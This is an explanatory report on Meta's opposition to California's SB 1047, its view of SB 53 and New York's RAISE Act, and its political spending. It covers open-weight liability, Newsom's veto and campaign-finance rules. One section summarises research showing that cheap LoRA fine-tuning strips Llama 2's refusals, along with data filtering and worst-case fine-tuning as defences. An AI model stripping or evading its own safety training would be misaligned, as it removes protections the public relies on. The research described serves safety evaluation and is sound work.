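# Meta's opposition to state frontier AI bills and its political spending in California

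## The three bills, Meta's stake in them, and how companies may spend on California elections

Meta Platforms, the California company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and Meta called it a positive step. In August 2025, Meta had announced a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to support California candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. In New York, the legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, and then narrowed it by agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul. Whether Meta's objections were sound and whether its election spending served the same end both depend on what the bills required and what California lets a company do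 with its money.

### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to use as a legal standard because there is no agreed test for it and developers want to know before training starts whether the rules will apply. The bills therefore rely mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and all of them set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

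The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "computing cluster" as any set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs operate well below the theoretical maximum, so a month is probably more realistic.

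Compute measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the first training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) or other material changes the developer makes. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

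Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which lets them watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a flaw or withdraw the model altogether.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public. Once the weights are released, the developer has no practical way to recall them. People can copy the model, run it unmonitored, and train it further, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one remains usable. Users value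 open weights for the same features. Researchers can study the model's internals, a small company can build on it without depending on a supplier, and a hospital or bank can keep its data in-house. A model made by copying or further training another developer's model is a derivative model, and how much responsibility the original developer should bear for derivatives became the most contentious issue in the debate over SB 1047.

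### What Meta had at stake in 2024

In 2024 Meta was the largest US company releasing open-weight models, the Llama family. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to their best models but kept the weights private. A rule that made open release legally risky would therefore have affected Meta's business much more than theirs. It would also have affected the outside developers who built on Llama.

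SB 1047 covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. That came to $10 million and $30 million for a model at the threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar training run. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fines look bearable for a company of Meta's size. But the Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order, and an order stopping a release would probably have worried Meta more than the fine.

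SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care over derivative models as well as the original. Meta argued that this would penalise the release of open weights and hurt startups. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled.

Meta also has its headquarters in California, in Menlo Park, and its interests before the legislature extend well beyond frontier models. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*, reported that the tech industry was spending on legislative candidates as it faced the prospect of regulation of both data centers and AI. Any goodwill earned by spending on an Assembly race would apply to every bill that member votes on, including those unrelated to frontier AI.

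### What the bills required

Senator Scott Wiener carried both California bills. Both include protection for employees who report dangers and a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. SB 1047 went much further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and it would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, to approve updates to the compute thresholds.

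New York's bill has two versions, which differ enough to need separate columns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the text the legislature passed in June 2025. Its definition of a frontier model also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced that text.

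| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; also anyone fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $100 million of total spending on frontier models, meaning models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from one for over $5 million | Same lines as SB 53 |
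| **Main duties** | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report on risk assessments; all publish a transparency report at release and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Published safety protocol and safeguards before release; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours | Close to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and share the cost of oversight |
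| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then up to 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger; damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for large developers; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
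| **Fate** | Newsom's veto, 29 September 2024 | Law since 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 | Hochul's signature, 19 December 2025, with amendments agreed | Hochul's signature, 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |

The rows on duties and penalties obscure a basic difference between the earlier and later bills. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could in principle have published its plans, followed them exactly and still broken the law. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no such rule. A large developer writes its own frontier safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it fails to publish the framework, misleads the public about it, departs from it or fails to report an incident. SB 53 sets no minimum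 level of safety for the framework to meet. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, gives public bodies some means of checking, and collects evidence for later policy.

The bills address roughly the same harms. SB 1047 covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model acting with little human oversight. The first version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All four texts are limited to catastrophes and don't address everyday complaints about AI, such as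 biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children.

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of California's later law. New York followed much the same path in nine months. Hochul objected that the June bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the amendments answered her objection by aligning the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York still kept the shorter reporting deadline and gave its financial regulator power to write further rules. That regulator has opened registration, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to sign up, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit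 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How a company may spend on California politics

Lobbying is paid contact with legislators, the governor's office or state agencies about a bill or a rule. A contribution is money or help given to a candidate's own campaign. *Committee Qualification* (2020), a manual from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), defines an independent expenditure as a payment for a communication that expressly urges voters to elect or defeat an identified candidate, or to pass or reject a ballot measure, and that isn't coordinated with the campaign it affects. A company can do all three in the same year. Lobbying reports list the bills a company tried to influence, while campaign filings list candidates and sums but have no place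 for a donor to name the bill it had in mind.

California caps contributions to candidates. For 2025 and 2026, FPPC's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* lists a limit per election of $5,900 from a person or company to a candidate for the state Senate or Assembly, and $39,200 to a candidate for governor. The primary and general elections count separately, so a company could give a legislative candidate $11,800 in 2026. The commission adds together contributions from affiliated entities, so a company can't multiply the limit by giving through its subsidiaries.

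Independent expenditures have no cap. A company may make them directly from its treasury or fund a committee that makes them. The FPPC's manual gives the hypothetical example of a property developer paying $12,000 for automated calls that tell people to vote for a candidate for governor. A committee that also contributes to state candidates may take only $9,800 a year from any one source for that purpose, but there is no limit on the money it raises for other uses. This rule makes super PACs possible and allows a single corporate donor to supply nearly all of a committee's budget. The state's voluntary spending ceilings for Assembly candidates, which bind only those who accept them, are $784,000 in the primary and $1,373,000 in the general election, so a donor with a few million dollars could match them in several districts at once.

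Spenders can avoid the contribution cap only if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Under the FPPC's *Made at the Behest; Independent versus Coordinated Expenditures*, a payment is not independent if the campaign requested it, or discussed the advertisement's content, timing or audience with whoever paid for or produced it. The commission also presumes coordination in situations such as when the spender shares a campaign strategist with the candidate or uses the candidate's private polling, but the spender can rebut that presumption. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution and is subject to the cap.

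Under the rule, a company's advertising for a candidate does not count as coordinated merely because the company earlier interviewed the candidate about issues that affect it or gave to the candidate's campaign. General-purpose committees may also share information with each other without that counting as coordination. So a company can legally find out where a candidate stands on AI regulation, give the maximum contribution, and then spend far more on its own campaign supporting the candidate.

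Large independent spending has long been part of California elections and is not limited to technology companies. In a memo, FPPC (2015) put independent political spending in the state's 2014 election cycle at more than $80.6 million, eight times the 2002 figure. The commission said contribution limits are meant to keep candidates from becoming, or seeming, beholden to large donors. Californians have long argued over how well the limits can do that when the same donors may spend unlimited amounts independently.

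### Timeline

The dates for the California bills come from the legislative trackers FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*) and BillSponsor (*California Senate Bill 1047*). The dates for New York's RAISE Act come from a press release by its Senate sponsor, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), and a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

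- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **28–29 August 2024:** The Assembly passes SB 1047 and the Senate gives its final approval.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **12 June 2025:** The New York Senate passes the RAISE Act.
- **August 2025:** Meta announces its California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or Meta California for short.
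- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act after securing a promise of amendments.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amendments.
- **3 November 2026:** California votes. At least nine Democrats with tech companies' backing win seats in the legislature, by Wolffe's count.

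## Meta's letters and public statements against SB 1047

In June 2024, Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter arguing against SB 1047. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* called it a marked departure for Meta, which had not publicly fought state AI regulation before. Wiener had invited criticism a month earlier in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), which told developers that more than three months remained for amendments and that he was "eager to work together" with them.

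The bill was still changing when Sherman wrote. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the version before that committee on 18 June. It required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, giving "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to identify specific tests sufficient to give that assurance. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release.

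### Standards that did not yet exist

Sherman objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This is a serious objection to the June text, which required a developer to name tests that were "sufficient" when nobody had agreed on what sufficient testing was. A developer could run the best tests available and still have to argue in court, after a disaster, about whether it should have run others.

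At the committee's hearing, Wiener answered that large developers had already gone to South Korea, a few weeks earlier, and publicly agreed to perform safety evaluations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Ari Kagan, a startup founder who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, named Google, Meta and OpenAI among those developers. The committee's staff likewise wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched both national and international guidelines and the procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

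Both sides could be right. A voluntary pledge lets the company decide whether its tests are good enough, while a statute may give that decision to the Attorney General and a judge. Meta could sincerely intend to test its models and still not want a court to judge whether those tests are adequate. Wiener wanted that outside check because nobody could know who would be running these companies in five years or what profit pressure they would face.

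### Open weights and other people's misuse

Sherman also wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and "disproportionate obligations on model developers". The second phrase comes from a San Francisco Chronicle report, which GovTech republished as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*. The report said Meta was concerned about being "on the hook" for how someone else used its technology. This concern applied most obviously to Meta's Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Sherman argued that the bill would discourage such releases.

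The worry came from the June text of the bill, under which a copy of a covered model with its safeguards removed still counted as a derivative of the original. A fine-tuned copy also counted, unless the fine-tuning was heavy enough to make whoever did it the developer. Wiener told the Chronicle that he had amended the bill to clarify when someone else's changes would end the original company's liability.

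He also called the liability extremely narrow, saying it covered only the most catastrophic outcomes, over which developers would probably face lawsuits under existing law anyway. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, which sponsored the bill, argued that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good justification should answer for the consequences.

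People on both sides of the debate over SB 1047 compared AI models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, compared an unsafe model to a car whose seat belts fail, for which the manufacturer pays. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to charging the manufacturer for crashes by drivers who had modified their cars. The comparison doesn't settle much, because users who remove a model's safeguards are modifying it, but the developer can foresee that they will.

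Sherman's argument about startups followed from his argument about open weights. He wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete." His point was that if Meta stopped releasing Llama, companies that couldn't afford to train their own models would lose something they built on. Wiener replied the same day, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." This didn't quite address Sherman's point, because the bill could lead Meta to stop releasing Llama even if it didn't cover startups or ban open sourcing.

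Wiener did engage with that version of the argument elsewhere. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that companies like Meta would stop releasing weights, and quoted his response to a sceptical crowd at the startup incubator Y Combinator: "I support open source." Meta's argument was coherent, but that does not settle whether the bill would have stopped open releases or how much that would have hurt startups.

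### Innovation in California

The broadest objection in Sherman's letter was that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". According to the Chronicle, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both said that it would push companies out of the state. The press accounts of the letter include no figures or studies supporting this. Sherman's language was milder than some of what legislators were reading at the time. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 startup founders and Y Combinator warned in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

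Wiener called threats to leave California a straw man, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices. He also pointed to the state's 2018 privacy law, which drew similar warnings before it passed but was not followed by an exodus. His first argument is stronger, because companies had little incentive to move if the bill would still apply to them. But it doesn't address the claim that companies might build or release less. The privacy law is an imperfect precedent for that claim because it regulated the handling of personal data and did not make developers answer for what others did with their software.

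### What Meta accepted and what it left out

Sherman told Wiener that Meta shared his goal of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models". Meta's objections in the press accounts concern how the bill pursued that goal. The quoted passages point to joint work by industry and governments on testing, which suggests that Meta wanted that work finished before duties were written into law. None of the three press accounts quotes a specific amendment that Meta proposed, though other companies did bargain over the text. Anthropic, for example, offered its support in exchange for changes that included dropping the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers.

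The Markup found that Meta's lengthy letters to lawmakers also said little about whistleblowers, as did those from Microsoft and Google. Meta declined to make Kevin McKinley, its policy lead for California, available to discuss the subject. The June version of the bill barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the Attorney General, or punishing those who did. Legislators strengthened these protections that summer, after current and former employees of AI companies complained that existing law protected only reports of illegal activity, when many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

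Meta may have had no objection to SB 1047's whistleblower protections, or it may have seen no advantage in arguing publicly against them. Meta later welcomed SB 53, which also included whistleblower protections, and this slightly favours the first explanation.

### The statement of August 2024

Meta restated its opposition on 29 August, the day the legislature gave the bill final approval. In an unsigned statement quoted by CalMatters (2024), the company said SB 1047 would "stifle AI development in California", hurt business growth and jobs, and "break from the state's long tradition of fostering open-source innovation". It called the bill "well intended but not ready to become law".

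Since June, Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, and the final text required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Kagan thought losing the division weakened the bill, but he still supported it. According to a supporters' history of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic came to support the bill, while OpenAI, Meta and Google stayed opposed.

Meta may have kept opposing SB 1047 because the final bill still made developers responsible for derivative models, which was a greater burden for a company that gave its weights away than for a closed developer such as Anthropic. It may instead have been opposed to any binding rule. Wiener hinted at this in his June reply, when he said that some in the tech sector opposed "any and all forms of AI regulation", though he didn't say that Meta was one of them. Meta's statements on this bill are consistent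 with both explanations. Its response to SB 53, a lighter bill, is better evidence of which is right.

### Yann LeCun's arguments

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also publicly opposed the bill, on broader grounds than Sherman. He argued that SB 1047 was based on speculative risks and that it regulated research, when laws should instead regulate products and uses.

LeCun was partly right about research. Several of the bill's duties began before training did, so it would have regulated development as well as finished products. Its outright prohibition was narrower. The June version barred developers from using a dangerous model commercially or publicly, or making it available for others to use in those ways, but not from studying it in-house. The $100 million threshold was also far above the budget of an ordinary university laboratory. The research the bill would have regulated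 was the training of very large models at a few rich companies, including LeCun's employer, Meta.

The bill's supporters conceded that the risks were speculative but disputed that this was a reason to wait. The Assembly committee's staff described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Kagan told the committee that current models did not pose the risks but that the next generation might. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and had ended up responding to damage already done. So the two sides disagreed about how much evidence of a danger a legislature needs before it acts, and early proof of harm is hard to provide when the harm is a mass-casualty attack.

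LeCun's second argument was not Meta's official position. Sherman endorsed the goal of developing the most capable models safely, and Meta had joined the pledge in Seoul to test for severe risks. Meta would have had little reason to do either if it thought those risks were imaginary, except perhaps for public relations. Although LeCun's remarks are good evidence of what a senior scientist at Meta believed, they only weakly indicate why the company opposed the bill.

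### The AI Alliance's call for a veto

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, published a statement supporting a veto of SB 1047. It said the bill placed undue burdens on open-source development that would chill innovation, limit startups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary systems. It argued that a veto would leave room for a "more balanced approach". The coalition had been making this case since May. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the group had complained in an earlier open letter that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models.

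The Alliance's arguments against the bill are close to those Meta made in its own name, and Meta helped found the group. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on one of the senator's town halls, described the group as backed by Meta and IBM. But the veto statement carries only the Alliance's name, and the coalition began with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including NASA, CERN, the Cleveland Clinic and Yale University. Membership alone doesn't make the statement the view of Meta or any other member, and no public record shows who at the Alliance drafted it or whether Meta approved the wording.

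The Alliance's warning about proprietary systems implies that closed developers would benefit from SB 1047. Some critics went further and accused the tech giants of drafting it. Wiener answered at the town hall that the big companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly". Google and OpenAI opposed it alongside Meta, so if the bill offered closed developers an advantage over open ones, those two companies evidently didn't think it outweighed the bill's drawbacks.

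### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted any framework to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

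Meta and Newsom shared two concerns. Both thought the science of testing was immature. Sherman cited missing benchmarks, and Newsom cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still writing. Both also worried about innovation, and Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's reasoning otherwise differed from Meta's. He did not mention Meta, open source, startups or liability, and the last three made up most of Meta's argument. His main objection, that the bill left out small models, would if anything support a broader law, which would have been worse for the startups Meta said it was defending. He also rejected the position closest to LeCun's, that there was no problem to solve. He wrote "I disagree" and added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

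Nothing in the public record shows that Sherman's letter, which was addressed to Wiener, influenced Newsom. Newsom had warned against over-regulation in May, before Sherman wrote, telling a symposium on generative AI that the state could put itself in a "perilous position" if it chased "a shiny object". He also heard the points he shared with Meta from others. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the lack of testing standards in an August letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She and other Californian members of Congress took their concerns directly to Newsom on 15 August, as House Science Committee Democrats told the Assembly's speaker a few days later. In a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied groups asked him to veto the bill, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and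 "untenable liability risks". Because so many people made similar arguments, the resemblance between Newsom's reasons and Meta's is weak evidence of who persuaded him.

Meta may still have influenced Governor Newsom's decision, since his veto message was a public justification and may not give all his reasons. An analysis of the veto collected by the Longterm Wiki reported that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, along with the opposition in Congress, as key factors. That is commentators' opinion, and it concerns the whole industry's campaign, not just Meta's. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom then convened a group of experts to study frontier models, and Wiener went on to write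 SB 53.

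## The open-weight objection tested against the bill texts and research

Meta's complaint that SB 1047 put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers rests on four claims, and the objection needs all of them:

1. The bill makes a developer answerable for harm done with modified copies of its model.
2. A developer that has released its weights can neither prevent those modifications nor undo them.
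3. The only way to comply is therefore to keep the weights private.
4. Keeping them private costs more in safety and innovation than it gains.

How well the claims hold up depends partly on which version of the bill they addressed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions dated from 5 June to 22 August 2024. Sherman wrote in June, so he was probably reading either the 5 June text or the Assembly privacy committee's rewrite for its 18 June hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) prints the old and new wording together, so a reader can compare both with the final August text.

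### How close Meta's models were to the threshold

None of these versions would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which was then the most powerful open-weight model. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter, or weight, in the model and each token (each word fragment in the training data). About two of the six go on processing the token and about four on working out how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

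6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches the figure Meta gave, which Understanding AI reported at the time, and is 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold. To exceed the threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or make both the model and its training data a little over 60 percent larger.

In June the committee's staff described the threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. A month later Meta was within a factor of three of it. The bill would not have covered anything Meta had already released, but Meta had good reason to expect it to cover the next generation.

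### Who answers for a modified copy

The 5 June text was strict. Before releasing a model, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using it to make a derivative that caused a critical harm. A dangerous ability counted as the model's own even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A fine-tuned copy still counted as a derivative unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute.

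The same text exempted derivatives from most of its requirements. The committee's staff noticed that a developer could copy its own model to another machine and call the copy a derivative. The committee closed this loophole by applying the duties to both models and derivatives. It also replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that many operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below the threshold, the original developer stayed responsible.

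The staff doubted that this cut-off was workable because it made the original developer guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original training compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. A leaked specification suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used in training. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency adjust the cut-off from 2027.

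The final text kept the 3 × 10^25 figure and added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, presented this as a protection for open developers. Gandhi told members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility passed to anyone else who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning. But it passed only if the fine-tuner met both conditions. Understanding AI put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. At those prices the dollar condition made no difference, and Meta would have remained responsible for someone else's $20 million fine-tune.

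Meta was therefore right that the bill made it answerable for other people's modifications of its models, including the cheap ones that people actually make. But it would not have been automatically liable for them, because the Attorney General had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to a late version of the bill, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model.

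### The shutdown duty

Nobody in the debate disputed that a developer can't recall weights it has released, but people disagreed about whether SB 1047 required it to. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought it did. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 and published by House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that the bill would make developers add "kill switches" to their systems, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could turn off.

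Wiener (2024) replied to her four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced them.

The final text supports him, but the June drafts were less clear. The 5 June version required a developer to be able to shut down all copies on machines that it or a computing cluster's operator controlled. It exempted models released under a licence that the parties had not individually negotiated, as most open models are. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exception was unnecessarily hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with a list of three things a developer had to be able to stop: training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled. The control limit covered only derivatives until the August text applied the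 words "controlled by a developer" to the model as well.

So Meta had some reason to worry about shutdown in June, but almost none by the end of August. Users still had a smaller concern, because operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, even one running an open model.

### Whether a developer can make modification harder

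Bloomberg Law reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition Meta helped found, argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it. This is correct for ordinary safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish tested the claim on Meta's models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). With one graphics processor and less than $200, they trained the largest Llama 2 chat model until it refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two test sets.

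Safety training mostly teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, so a little further training can make the model answer again. A developer might do better by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project involving EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, an improvement of more than tenfold over earlier defences. They did no worse on unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

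This is real progress, though the attack was small. At the 2024 computing price of about a dollar per 10^18 operations, it would have cost about $12. An attacker with $2 million could afford to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on some 800 billion tokens, about 2,700 times as many as this attack used. The attacker would have trouble finding that much relevant text, which is probably much of why filtering helps. Filtering would help less against cyberattacks, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly filter them out and still have a useful model.

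So Meta's claim about prevention was close to true in 2024. It is a little less true now, particularly for biology, but only for developers who plan for prevention before training begins. No one can add the filter to a model whose weights are already public.

### Complying without keeping the weights private

The June rewrite's requirement of "reasonable assurance" extended to derivatives, and the term was defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. A developer of an open-weight model would have had to vouch for copies it had never seen, and it is hard to think of tests that could have supported such an assurance.

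The final text required developers to take reasonable care, a standard from negligence law. When testing a model, they had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, but they did not have to guarantee what others would do. In judging care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

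The comparison with other developers could have hurt Meta. Its closest rivals kept their weights private, so their protocols would probably look stronger than anything an open developer could offer. Meta also could not have used Llama's licence to shift liability to users, because the bill voided any contract that did so in exchange for access.

After the change to reasonable care, the bill also still banned outright the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including the risk from its derivatives. Whether an open-weight developer could comply therefore depended on how dangerous a determined outsider could make its model.

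Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can test how dangerous it could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and compared it with other models on tests of dangerous skills. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level the company classed as high risk, and OpenAI then released the weights.

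A company with results like these would have had a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, even for a model above the threshold. If the tests had shown that the model was dangerous, no safeguard available at the time would have made an open release safe, and the company would have had to withhold the weights. The claim that compliance meant withholding weights is therefore true only of dangerous models. Some of the bill's supporters were happy with that. One told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, somebody should have stopped it anyway.

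Meta's better argument is that the bill left developers uncertain about how to comply, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could comply. The bill did not specify whether a court could weigh a model's benefits, such as its use in finding and fixing security flaws, against the damage from one attack. Understanding AI argued that lawyers at big companies would advise caution wherever a reading of the law exposed the company to millions of dollars in liability. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, said that he would struggle to know what he had to do to comply. The uncertainty was a real deterrent, and the move to a reasonable care standard reduced it but did not remove it.

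### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act ask of an open developer

SB 53 treats an open release much like any other. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing weights fits that definition, so the developer must provide the usual transparency report. A large developer's report must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks.

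SB 53 omits the provisions that troubled Meta in 2024. It has no shutdown requirement and does not hold the original developer responsible for any category of derivatives. A large developer's framework must cover security against theft or tampering, but only for unreleased weights. The law does not require the company to test how its model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, although a framework that left this out would be a poor account of the risks of open release.

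New York's final law is close to this. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it requires no third-party audits and exempts academic research. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A model that anyone can download will almost certainly be operating there.

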